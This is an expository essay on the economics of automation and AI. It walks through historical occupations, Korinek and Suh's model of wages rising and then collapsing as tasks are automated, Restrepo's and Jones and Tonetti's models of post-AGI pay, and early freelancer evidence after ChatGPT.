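Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention* reports that International Harvester had its first production-ready mechanical picker at work on a Mississippi plantation in 1943. Abbott writes that machines had largely replaced hand picking by the 1950s, but that seems early. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust*, about another picker's inventor, dates the start of the change to around 1954.

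Many workers had already left by then. The rural Black population of the South fell by 21% between 1940 and 1950, and defence jobs in the North drew many sharecroppers away during the war. Machines were too rare in the 1940s to have caused most of this decline, and growers wanted them partly because workers were leaving. The mechanical picker later eliminated the work of people who had stayed, but not everyone who left cotton was displaced by it.

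### How much three cases can show

| | Bank tellers | Telephone operators | Cotton pickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task automated | Routine cash handling | Connecting local calls | Removing seeds |
| Work that remained | Other counter services and sales | Long-distance, information and emergency calls | Growing and picking |
| Who gained | Banks and customers; no clear evidence of a raise for tellers | AT&T; experienced operators kept work for longer | Slaveholders, later landowners |
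| What ended the first stage | Mobile and online banking | Wider dialling and electronic switching | Mechanical pickers |
| Length of the first stage | About 40 years | About 30 years | About 150 years |

All three occupations are famous partly because the remaining work later shrank or disappeared, so they cannot show how often partial automation ends this way. Historians rarely study an occupation that lost one task to machines and then continued without much change. To estimate how common reversal is, a researcher would have to list every occupation that lost an important task, without knowing what happened next, and then follow all of them.

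Bessen's census comparison comes closer to this because it starts from a complete list of occupations. But it counts only occupations that vanished, so it would miss a 39% fall like the tellers'. It also stops in 2010, when bank teller still looked like a job that had survived automation. Bessen still used tellers as an example in his 2015 book.

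## How wages across an economy rise and then fall as automation spreads

A weaver or bank teller who loses her job can look for work in another trade, and the pay there limits her loss. If machines take over tasks in every trade at once, that pay changes too. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that land was scarce and people were plentiful before the Industrial Revolution, so wages stayed near subsistence. Since then machines have multiplied much faster than people, making labour the bottleneck. Its value has grown along with output, which has risen about twentyfold in advanced countries. Korinek sees no reason for labour to remain the bottleneck once machines can do everything people can.

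*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as automation advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, wages rise with automation for a long time, then begin to fall before AGI arrives.

### Two regions

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how hard they are for a machine. They suggest measuring difficulty by the amount of computing a task requires, which can differ greatly from how hard it feels to a person. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more computing than adding a column of figures. At any moment, machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level rises as technology improves. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

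The economy has K units of capital, meaning machines of all kinds, and L units of labour. On a task within the machines' reach, one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labour. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, and A measures general productivity. As long as labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines cannot, and

output = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

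wage = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (output/L)^(1/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

In the wage equation, output/L carries the productivity effect and 1−Φ the displacement effect, and the power 1/σ magnifies both.

Labour is scarce when each human task gets less work than each automated one. Machines spread K units over a share Φ of the tasks, and people spread L units over the remaining 1−Φ. The amounts per task are equal when

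Φ = K/(K+L)

Past this boundary the economy is in a second region, where some people go back to tasks that machines can also do. Output is A × (K+L), so a unit of labour and a unit of capital both earn A. The boundary does not depend on σ, so even very strong complementarity cannot keep wages above A beyond it.

### A worked example

One of Korinek and Suh's illustrations has ten units of capital, one unit of labour and σ at 0.2, which makes the tasks strong complements. With A set to 1, the wage is output multiplied by the share of tasks left to people, all raised to the fifth power.

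| Share of tasks machines can do (Φ) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% (10/11) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Through most of automation's spread, nearly all the gains go to workers. The wage peaks at almost seven times its original level when machines can do 82% of tasks. Beyond this turning point, more automation lowers pay, even though people still do nearly a fifth of all tasks at that stage and none of those tasks has become easier to automate. By the time machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, the wage is back at its original level, although output is eleven times as high.

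Early on, automation increases output by a larger percentage than it reduces workers' tasks. When the share of tasks automated, Φ, rises from 50% to 52%, people lose 4% of their tasks and output grows by 5%. When Φ rises from 88% to 90%, they lose about 17% of their remaining tasks and output grows by only 3%.

The strong complementarity between tasks that made labour so valuable also makes wages fall steeply once human work stops being scarce. A worker's pay relative to a machine's earnings equals the ratio of machine work in each automated task to human work in each human task, raised to the power 1/σ, which is 5 here. At the turning point the ratio is 2.2, so a worker earns as much as 51 machines. At 90% automation the ratio is 1.1, and a worker earns only as much as 1.7 machines.

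When automation takes over part of a job, the worker gains by spending the freed time on the tasks that remain. But as workers across the economy make this shift, it eventually lowers their wages, because each hour moved into the remaining tasks makes labor there less scarce.

The figure of nearly a fifth depends on the numbers chosen. In Korinek and Suh's other illustration, which has equal amounts of capital and labour and σ at 0.5, the wage rises by only 46%. It peaks when machines can do 29% of tasks and is back at its starting level by the time they can do 50%. So the model gives good reason to expect a turning point before full automation, but locating that point requires knowing how much capital there is and how well tasks substitute for one another.

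### The race between automation and capital

The worked example holds the stock of machines constant, but in a real economy it would grow. Automation raises what a machine earns, so people build more machines, which makes labour scarce again. If capital in the example doubles from 10 units to 20 when the economy is 90% automated, the wage rises from 1.6 to 12. The turning point moves from 82% to 89% automation, and the boundary from 91% to 95%.

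Wages therefore depend on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast machines are built. Korinek and Suh show that, however much people save, the wage must lie between two limits. The lower limit is the wage with no new capital, which follows the path in the table. The upper limit is the wage if investors could instantly build every machine worth building, and it keeps rising as long as some tasks can only be done by people. At full automation, the upper limit drops to A, which the lower limit has already reached. More capital can't raise wages then, because a new machine doesn't make workers more valuable if it can do everything they do.

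If the hardest tasks stretch out endlessly, so that machines never reach the last of them, the outcome depends on speed. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages in the long run respond to the pace of automation like this:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| above 18% | none, after a fall to A |

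Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. (The paper's proposition gives a labour share of one for this range, but its appendix proof yields zero.) Above 18%, tasks become automatable faster than the economy can build machines to do them.

These speed limits are this high only because capital in the simulations is extremely productive. When machines do nearly everything, each unit of capital produces output worth half its own value every year. If it produced 30% instead, the limits would fall from 9% and 18% to 4% and 8%. Because the size of the limits depends so much on this assumption, it is a less reliable result than their existence.

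In the simulations, wages also depend on investment, and even in ordinary times they grow only because investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh begin with machines able to do 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, values chosen so that workers get 66% of income. With that much capital, wages peak when about 58% of tasks can be automated. The simulated economy starts slightly past that point, so further automation would lower wages from the first day if no capital were added.

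### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four ways automation might proceed. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
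| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, then a long tail slowly | Collapse, then recover from around year 9 |

In the "bout of automation" scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, perhaps most office work, while other tasks stay out of reach for technical, legal or cultural reasons. At first there is too little capital to make labour scarce in the remaining tasks, so wages collapse much as in the aggressive scenario. As capital accumulates, labour becomes scarce again around year 9 and wages resume their growth. Automating the same tasks over several decades might never have lowered wages, so the fall is due more to the speed of automation than to its extent.

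When wages collapse, they fall to 0.5, little more than a third of the initial wage of about 1.4 implied by the model's starting values. Output still grows by 18% a year in the long run of the AGI scenarios. The model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so the household grows rich even as its wages collapse. People who own little besides their ability to work would see their income fall with their wages.

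A recovery after nine years may also come too late for many workers who lived through the fall in wages. The model leaves out retraining, debts and lost careers, so its workers return to high pay as soon as labour is scarce.

### Slower automation and jobs reserved for people

Korinek and Suh ask how fast a government would let automation proceed if it cared only about wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would do nothing for 14 years, because until then the natural pace suits workers. After that it would hold automation to a steady rate, and wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but grows until the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. A government that cared about total income would therefore look for ways to share the output instead of slowing automation, as long as it trusted itself to do so.

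A society might also keep some tasks for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour can stay scarce even when full automation is technically possible.

In the worked example, the effect on wages depends on what share of tasks the law reserves for people. If it reserved 20% of tasks, the wage would be 6.6 with ten units of capital. More capital could never raise it above about 7.5, because the economy would then have all the machine work it could use. Reserving 5% of tasks would do nothing for wages with ten units of capital. It would start to help only above 19 units of capital per unit of labour, but the wage could eventually reach 42 as capital grew. Reserved work would therefore need to be a substantial part of the economy to support the pay of a whole workforce,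 and a few thousand priests and judges would not be enough.

Korinek and Suh, drawing on an earlier paper by Korinek and Juelfs, give two reasons why such reservations may not last. If AI judges are much fairer and more consistent than human ones, people may find it hard to defend leaving verdicts to humans. And once robots are good enough, customers may be unable to tell whether a person is providing the service. For example, a robot priest might make small mistakes to pass as human.

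### Total pay and pay per job

A wage collapse may not show up in the pay of people who still have jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies an economy that uses physical capital, people and "artificial labour", which does work like a person but can be owned and multiplied by investors like a machine. A job needs a person unless machines can do all of its core tasks.

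Suppose every job has five core tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks in the economy. When machines can do 90% of tasks, 41% of jobs still need a person. That share falls to 4.9% at 99% automation and 0.5% at 99.9%. Near full automation, each tenfold cut in the tasks machines can't do also cuts the number of jobs that need a person about tenfold.

If nothing else changes, total labour income shrinks in proportion to the number of remaining jobs, so the average income per job stays the same. That average can also rise. For example, if better AI tools and more capital double the value of human work while automation goes from 99% to 99.9%, total labour income falls by 80%, but income per remaining job roughly doubles.

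Income per job is not the same as a worker's pay, however. Edhan and Hellman point out that if the supply of labour stays constant, the wage for a unit of labour collapses along with total wages. Their model does not determine how a constant workforce would share a vanishing number of jobs. If everyone kept working, more people or hours would go into each job and hourly pay would fall. The people in the surviving jobs could keep their high pay only if something kept other workers out of those jobs.

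American bank tellers are a milder example of the same pattern. Their typical real pay rose after 2010 while their numbers shrank, which together imply that the total paid to tellers fell by roughly a quarter. Anyone who tracks only the pay of people still in an occupation can miss most of a decline like this.

The number of surviving jobs also depends on the assumption that each job's tasks are a random mix. If the tasks within a job are similar, as a truck driver's are, a machine that can do one can probably do the others, so fewer jobs last until the final stage.

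Edhan and Hellman mainly ask who finances the machines. Workers' savings fund part of the investment, so automation that cuts wages too early can reduce its own funding. "Breakaway" is the point at which the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to keep investment going without workers' money. Before breakaway, a fall in wages could slow the building of the machines that would have made labour scarce again. After it, investment no longer depends on workers' savings, but it may still be too slow to help their wages.

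### More machines or more automated tasks

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, an expansion of AI lowers the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1/α, a threshold higher than existing estimates of that elasticity. Edhan and Hellman find the same threshold for how more artificial labour affects labour income. In their model, α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, so if that share is a third, the elasticity would have to be above 3. *Automation and Aging* finds that when the elasticity is between 1 and 1/α, AI raises wages but lowers the labour share, because output grows faster than pay.

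This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because Edhan and Hellman's threshold applies when the economy adds artificial labour while the share of automated tasks stays the same. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, adding capital with Φ held constant raises wages as long as labour is scarce. Wages fall in their scenarios because machines spread to new tasks.

Estimates of the elasticity are also a weak guide to its future value if AI changes it. An agent that can run an office for a week is a better substitute for an office manager than a chatbot that drafts letters. *Automation and Aging* itself finds that the wage falls in the limit where AI substitutes perfectly for labour.

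### How much depends on the assumptions

Korinek and Suh drop the assumption that workers are identical in an extension where workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Those whose skills machines have matched earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead. The rest benefit from automation, and they gain more as their numbers shrink. If some people always stay ahead of the machines, a shrinking group earns more and more while almost everyone else loses out. Each worker reaches her own turning point when machines match her skills, so the economy has no single one.

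*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of worker and finds a different sequence. Wages fall during the transition for workers whom AI can replace, then rise again once their pay settles at a constant fraction of output. Workers who complement AI gain throughout, because firms need them both to use AI and to build it. Average wages may therefore rise and then fall even if no particular worker's wages follow that path. In the British cotton industry, for example, hand spinners lost their work just as the weavers' best years began.

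New kinds of work have supported wages before, such as railway jobs in Victorian Britain and the secretarial jobs that young American women took when telephone switchboards closed. Korinek and Suh nonetheless treat the set of tasks as fixed, arguing that new jobs only recombine old tasks. For example, writing prompts for an AI involves deciding what one wants, wording it, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots.

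The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the economy may come to need more of the elements that only people can do, even if the elements themselves never change. In the worked example, new work that moved the automated share from 90% back to 82% would raise the wage from 1.6 to 6.8. Korinek and Suh's model excludes this shift because it holds the mix of tasks constant. The shift matters less as machines improve, since a new job made entirely of tasks that machines can do creates no need for people.

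In the main model, machines' reach grows at a constant exponential rate that nothing in the economy affects. *Data-Driven Automation* replaces this with a loop in which work produces data that train machines to do more of the work. Automation can then be fast at first, especially in a core of related activities whose data help automate one another, with the wider economy following later. If the capital stock doesn't grow, the last tasks are automated slowly. The share of tasks left to people declines as a power of time, so it might be 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty.

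A long tail of this kind would give capital time to catch up, but it would not guarantee rising pay, because long-run wages still stagnate in that model when tasks are complements. Hémous and colleagues also found that high wages encourage inventors to automate, so a pay rise near the turning point could speed up the later fall in wages.

Korinek and Suh consider two other changes to this part of the model, which have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, general productivity A grows rapidly and raises wages, even after they have fallen to the level of a machine's earnings. But if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, capital accumulation eventually falls behind automation, however slow automation is. When a tenth of income goes to such a factor, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops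 being scarce after 25. That result depends on the strong assumption that there is no other technical progress. Wages have risen for two centuries even though the amount of land is fixed. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not model them together.

In the model, a machine is exactly as good as a person at every task it can do, and it never improves at those tasks. Real machines do improve at them, which helps raise wages. Doubling every machine's productivity affects workers the same way as doubling the number of machines, which raised the wage from 1.6 to 12 at 90% automation. The table may therefore exaggerate the fall in wages if AI gets better at its old tasks as quickly as it takes on new ones.

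The model also assumes that any machine can switch to any task as soon as that task can be automated. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in another extension, where a newly automated set of tasks needs its own equipment, such as computing power for AI. At first there is none, so people keep doing the work, and a shortage of chips protects them for a while. As data centres are built, the new computing power competes directly with workers and wages fall. Once it has taken over those tasks completely, further investment complements the work people have moved on to, and wages rise again.

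## How long human bottlenecks last and what labour earns afterwards

Korinek and Suh assume the pace of automation, so their model cannot show how long people will keep the hardest tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the pace from American history and conclude that such tasks will hold back growth for decades. Restrepo focuses more on the later period when AI can do all valuable work and growth no longer depends on people.

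### Automation's part in past growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to machines once they can do it as cheaply as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do.

Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and labour do not explain:

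productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with other gains, such as better organisation. In American private business, it was about −0.1% a year from 1950 to 2023. Over that period, capital's share averaged 35% and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together with baseline growth, these figures give the observed growth of 1.2% a year.

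These estimates require a count of the tasks that machines took over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines began to do them. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next require more hours of human labour, on average, than the other tasks people still do. The assumption rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

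If the assumption holds, each round of automation frees a lot of labour for the tasks that remain. This economy-wide focus effect is large enough to explain all the measured growth in labour's productivity, which would mean that people have barely improved at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

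They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. This figure is fragile, however. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, put automation's contribution at around half. And if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum estimate of machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

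The evidence for bottlenecks themselves is stronger. Computer chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. One would expect this if computing cannot easily replace the other inputs to production.

### What unlimited software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

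Suppose machines became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now earns a share s of all income, and nothing else changed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(1−s). If the share is small, the percentage gain in output is about equal to the share. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is under 1%.

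| Share of income earned by the tasks that become unlimited | Output gain, σ = 0.2 | Output gain, σ = 0.3 | Output gain, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that, in the published version of Jones's essay, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it would raise GDP by an estimated 19%. That estimate matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2.

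These modest gains in output can come with large changes in pay. A task that machines can do without limit no longer earns anything, so all income goes to the tasks that are still scarce. Their income is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose a third of income goes to office workers, a third to other workers and a third to the owners of capital, with σ at 0.3. If AI can then do unlimited office work, GDP rises by 19% and the other workers' pay rises by 78%. If the office workers can't find other work, total pay still falls by 11%, much as it did in the cloth mill. If they can retrain, they earn wages again, but they make labour for the remaining work less scarce, so the other workers' pay rises less.

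In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones applies the same reasoning to single jobs. He thinks automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay, and gives radiologists as an example. He expects pay to fall in jobs where AI does everything, and his example is Uber drivers.

### Slow growth and three possible endings

Jones and Tonetti use their estimates to simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research, and research improves the machines. In one set of simulations, machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

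If past trends continue, growth accelerates very slowly. In the March 2026 version of the paper, it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. The figures in Jones's May slides are slightly higher, with growth rising from 2% to 2.3%, 2.6% and eventually 3% over the following decades. In the faster case, growth starts at 4.7% and climbs to 13%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's critical review of the work, gives 2040 as the year growth reaches 13%.

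Workers' eventual share of income depends on the last few tasks.

| What machines can eventually do | Labour share in the long run | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| All but 3% of tasks | Rises to 100% | Speeds up, then falls to about 0.5% a year |
| An ever-growing share, but never quite all | Stays a little under two-thirds | Keeps speeding up for many decades |
| Every task, by some definite date | Falls to zero | Explodes |

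In the first case, effective capital becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, and income can grow only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do. In the third case, labour is no longer scarce.

If past trends continue, the growth figures in all three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a government could not use even good growth statistics to determine which outcome to prepare for. In the faster simulations, the paths separate within a few decades, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. The model produces this infinite income, which is not a forecast, because nothing in it limits growth once machines do everything.

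### Pay when computing power can replace a worker

Restrepo starts from the third case. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, must keep increasing for growth to continue indefinitely. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without its price soaring. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

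In the long run, machines do at least part of every bottleneck task. If people alone did one of these tasks, their limited number would hold back everything else, and moving some compute to that task would raise output. People can still work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them.

Once AI and robots can do a worker's job, the worker's wage depends on how much compute their labour saves. Suppose AI and robots need 40 units of compute to do what an electrician does in an hour, and each unit could produce $1 of output in another use. Hiring the electrician frees 40 units, so an hour of her work is worth $40. Firms would use compute instead if they had to pay her more, and competition between them stops them from paying much less. Her wage stays above zero as long as compute is scarce enough to have other valuable uses.

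More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower her pay. If a better algorithm cut the compute needed for every task to a tenth, replacing her would take four units, but each unit would produce $10 elsewhere, so she would still earn $40. If the improvement applied only to electrical work and that was all she could do, her wage would drop to about $4.

Supplementary work pays even less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. Firms leave this work to people only because enough of them will do it for less than that. It can provide familiar jobs but not growing wages.

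The labour share falls because the number of people stays roughly constant while compute keeps growing. Suppose a country's workers together can do as much as 100 million units of compute. If the country also has 100 million units of compute, workers receive half of all income. As compute grows, their pay stays the same, but their share of income falls to 10% at 900 million units and 1% at 9.9 billion.

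Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take decades. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Total computing power has grown about a thousandfold every twenty years since 1980. At that rate, matching 8 billion brains would take three to five decades. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same work, which would bring the date forward.

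Automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income, but only up to a point. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While the labour share is above that level, further automation lowers the share but raises wages.

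Pay can also keep rising after AGI if AI does research. In a second version of Restrepo's model, new ideas make each unit of compute more productive, which raises the value of work that saves compute. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), output grows by 30% a year and wages by 10%. Because wages grow more slowly than output, the labour share still tends to zero.

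### Why total pay can be higher than before AGI

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. If 1% of the workforce, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce what they used to produce. If their combined pay in the AI economy were lower than that, total output would rise when they left, because pay in a competitive market equals what workers add to output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so their combined pay cannot be lower.

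The proof covers total pay, so particular workers can still lose. It also assumes constant returns to scale and that only labour and compute are scarce. If farms and data centres compete for land, people in the zone might be unable to afford the land they used before. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. But workers who own no land would receive none of the rents, so their incomes could fall even if the combined total rose.

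In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the more basic objection that the comparison in his proof starts from an economy with no compute, while today's workers already benefit from partial automation. It is unclear whether these workers would gain from moving to full automation, especially if AI takes over their most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that great wealth could give the owners of AI enough political power to stop workers from receiving what they add to output.

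Their point about the starting date largely reconciles Restrepo's result with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. In that model's worked example, the wage is 1 before any automation, rises to 6.8 at the turning point and falls back to 1 when labour stops being scarce. Restrepo's result holds because the wage never falls below its starting level. Workers lose only what they gained after automation began, but that is most of their pay at the turning point.

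The value of machine time explains the loss. At the turning point there are ten machines for every worker, crowded into the tasks they can do, and each machine earns about 0.13. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, each earns 1, more than seven times as much. Over the same period, a worker goes from earning as much as 51 machines to earning as much as one.

A zone without further automation could not protect the earlier wage, because people would have to take their machines with them. One worker with ten machines could produce 8.2 in such a zone, the same as at the turning point. But renting the ten machines would now cost 10, because their owners could earn that much outside the zone.

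The two models also differ on how much machine time a person can replace. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour at every task machines can do, so the final wage equals the earnings of one machine. Restrepo allows tasks to need very different amounts of compute, and people move to the tasks where they save the most compute. In his model the electrician earns what 40 units of compute earn, and her pay could be higher or lower than today's. Nobody yet knows how much compute it will take to replace most workers, or what that compute could earn elsewhere, so neither model can show whether typical pay after AGI would exceed today's.

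### Gradual and sudden losses

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. On one, AI can already do a task, but compute is scarce, so firms automate the task only when compute becomes cheap enough. Wages change smoothly on this path, and total pay rises throughout, although pay for particular skills can fall for a time. By the time machines take over a worker's last task, her wage already equals the cost of the compute that replaces her, so it doesn't drop suddenly.

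On the other path, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for a system that works. Workers who do the tasks AI can't yet do can earn a large premium because they are scarce. Once a system can do the last of those tasks, firms adopt it at once and the premium disappears. In the cloth mill, the first path is like an expensive loom that gradually gets cheaper, and the second is like a loom that is cheap from the time it is invented.

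Thompson and colleagues expect wages to adjust suddenly in some jobs and gradually in others, because tasks differ so much in the computing power and new methods needed to automate them. An accountant might lose her wage premium overnight, while a nurse's wages adjust over twenty years.

### How soon the last bottlenecks could fall

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow even after AI becomes capable of everything. Many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people, and cheaper chips may not close the gap. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

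More recent evidence points to a faster transition. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the same technology and projects that it will reach 23% of firms, accounting for 60% of employment, by 2035. Large firms adopt first because they can spread the fixed cost of training a system over more work. Better algorithms can also make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic advances between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

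One of their examples is now out of date. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16% in August 2025, so they suggested that matching people on it might take many orders of magnitude more compute. Later models have scored far higher.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. They disagree mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, arguing that robots now mainly need more data, more compute and ordinary hardware engineering.

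Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. This is largely right for wages. If energy becomes the bottleneck, growth may still be slow, but the owners of power plants will collect the premium that scarce workers used to earn, so wages can be low even when bottlenecks are severe.

The forecast of capable robots by 2030 has less support. It relies partly on the growing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and extending that trend to physical work is Bayesian Investor's own conjecture. Jones points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race for them. But his and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show a recent break from past trends. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the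 disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links.

Some tasks may last because machines have little data to learn from. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of automation, the share of tasks left to people would halve about every 40 years. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn from the data that work generates, and each halving takes longer than the one before if the capital stock doesn't grow. People could then keep the last tasks for a very long time.

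How long a lack of data protects a task from automation depends on how well AI can apply what it learns from other tasks. Bayesian Investor thinks modern systems already do this well enough that the long tail of slow-to-automate tasks is a poor guide to the future. Firms can also produce the missing data by recording people at work. An electrician's skill may be hard to learn from existing records, but if her work is one of the last bottlenecks and pays well as a result, firms have a good reason to film it.

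## What has happened to pay and employment under AI so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so economists now have four years of data in which to look for a rise in pay followed by a fall. Changes should appear early among freelancers, because their clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off.

### Translators and web developers on one platform

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared freelancers on a popular international platform before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers. The designers served as the comparison group because ChatGPT could do little of their work. The 2026 journal version has the same overall results.

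Qiao and colleagues then matched freelancers who had similar experience, prices and ratings before the release. This left 2,276 people in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web development comparison. The data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If translators' jobs fell by 12% and designers' jobs by 3%, for example, the estimated loss due to ChatGPT would be about 9%. Qiao and colleagues made the comparison in three ways.

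| Comparison | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched designers | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Matched designers, allowing each market its own trend | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Weighted mix of designers | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The direction is the same in every row, but the earnings estimates vary by a factor of two or three. They are also hard to interpret as changes in pay. The estimates use the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined at zero, and these freelancers had no work in their own field in about four months out of five. The usual fix is to add a dollar to every month's earnings. A move from nothing to $300 then counts about eight times as much as a move from $300 to $600, so the result depends heavily on how often people found any work.

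A difference-in-differences comparison can rule out causes that affect both groups equally, such as a slowdown across the whole platform, but not causes that affect only one group. Translators, developers and designers followed similar trends in the six months before ChatGPT, which is reassuring, but six months is a short period. The method also measures only relative changes, so web developers would seem to gain if demand for construction design fell.

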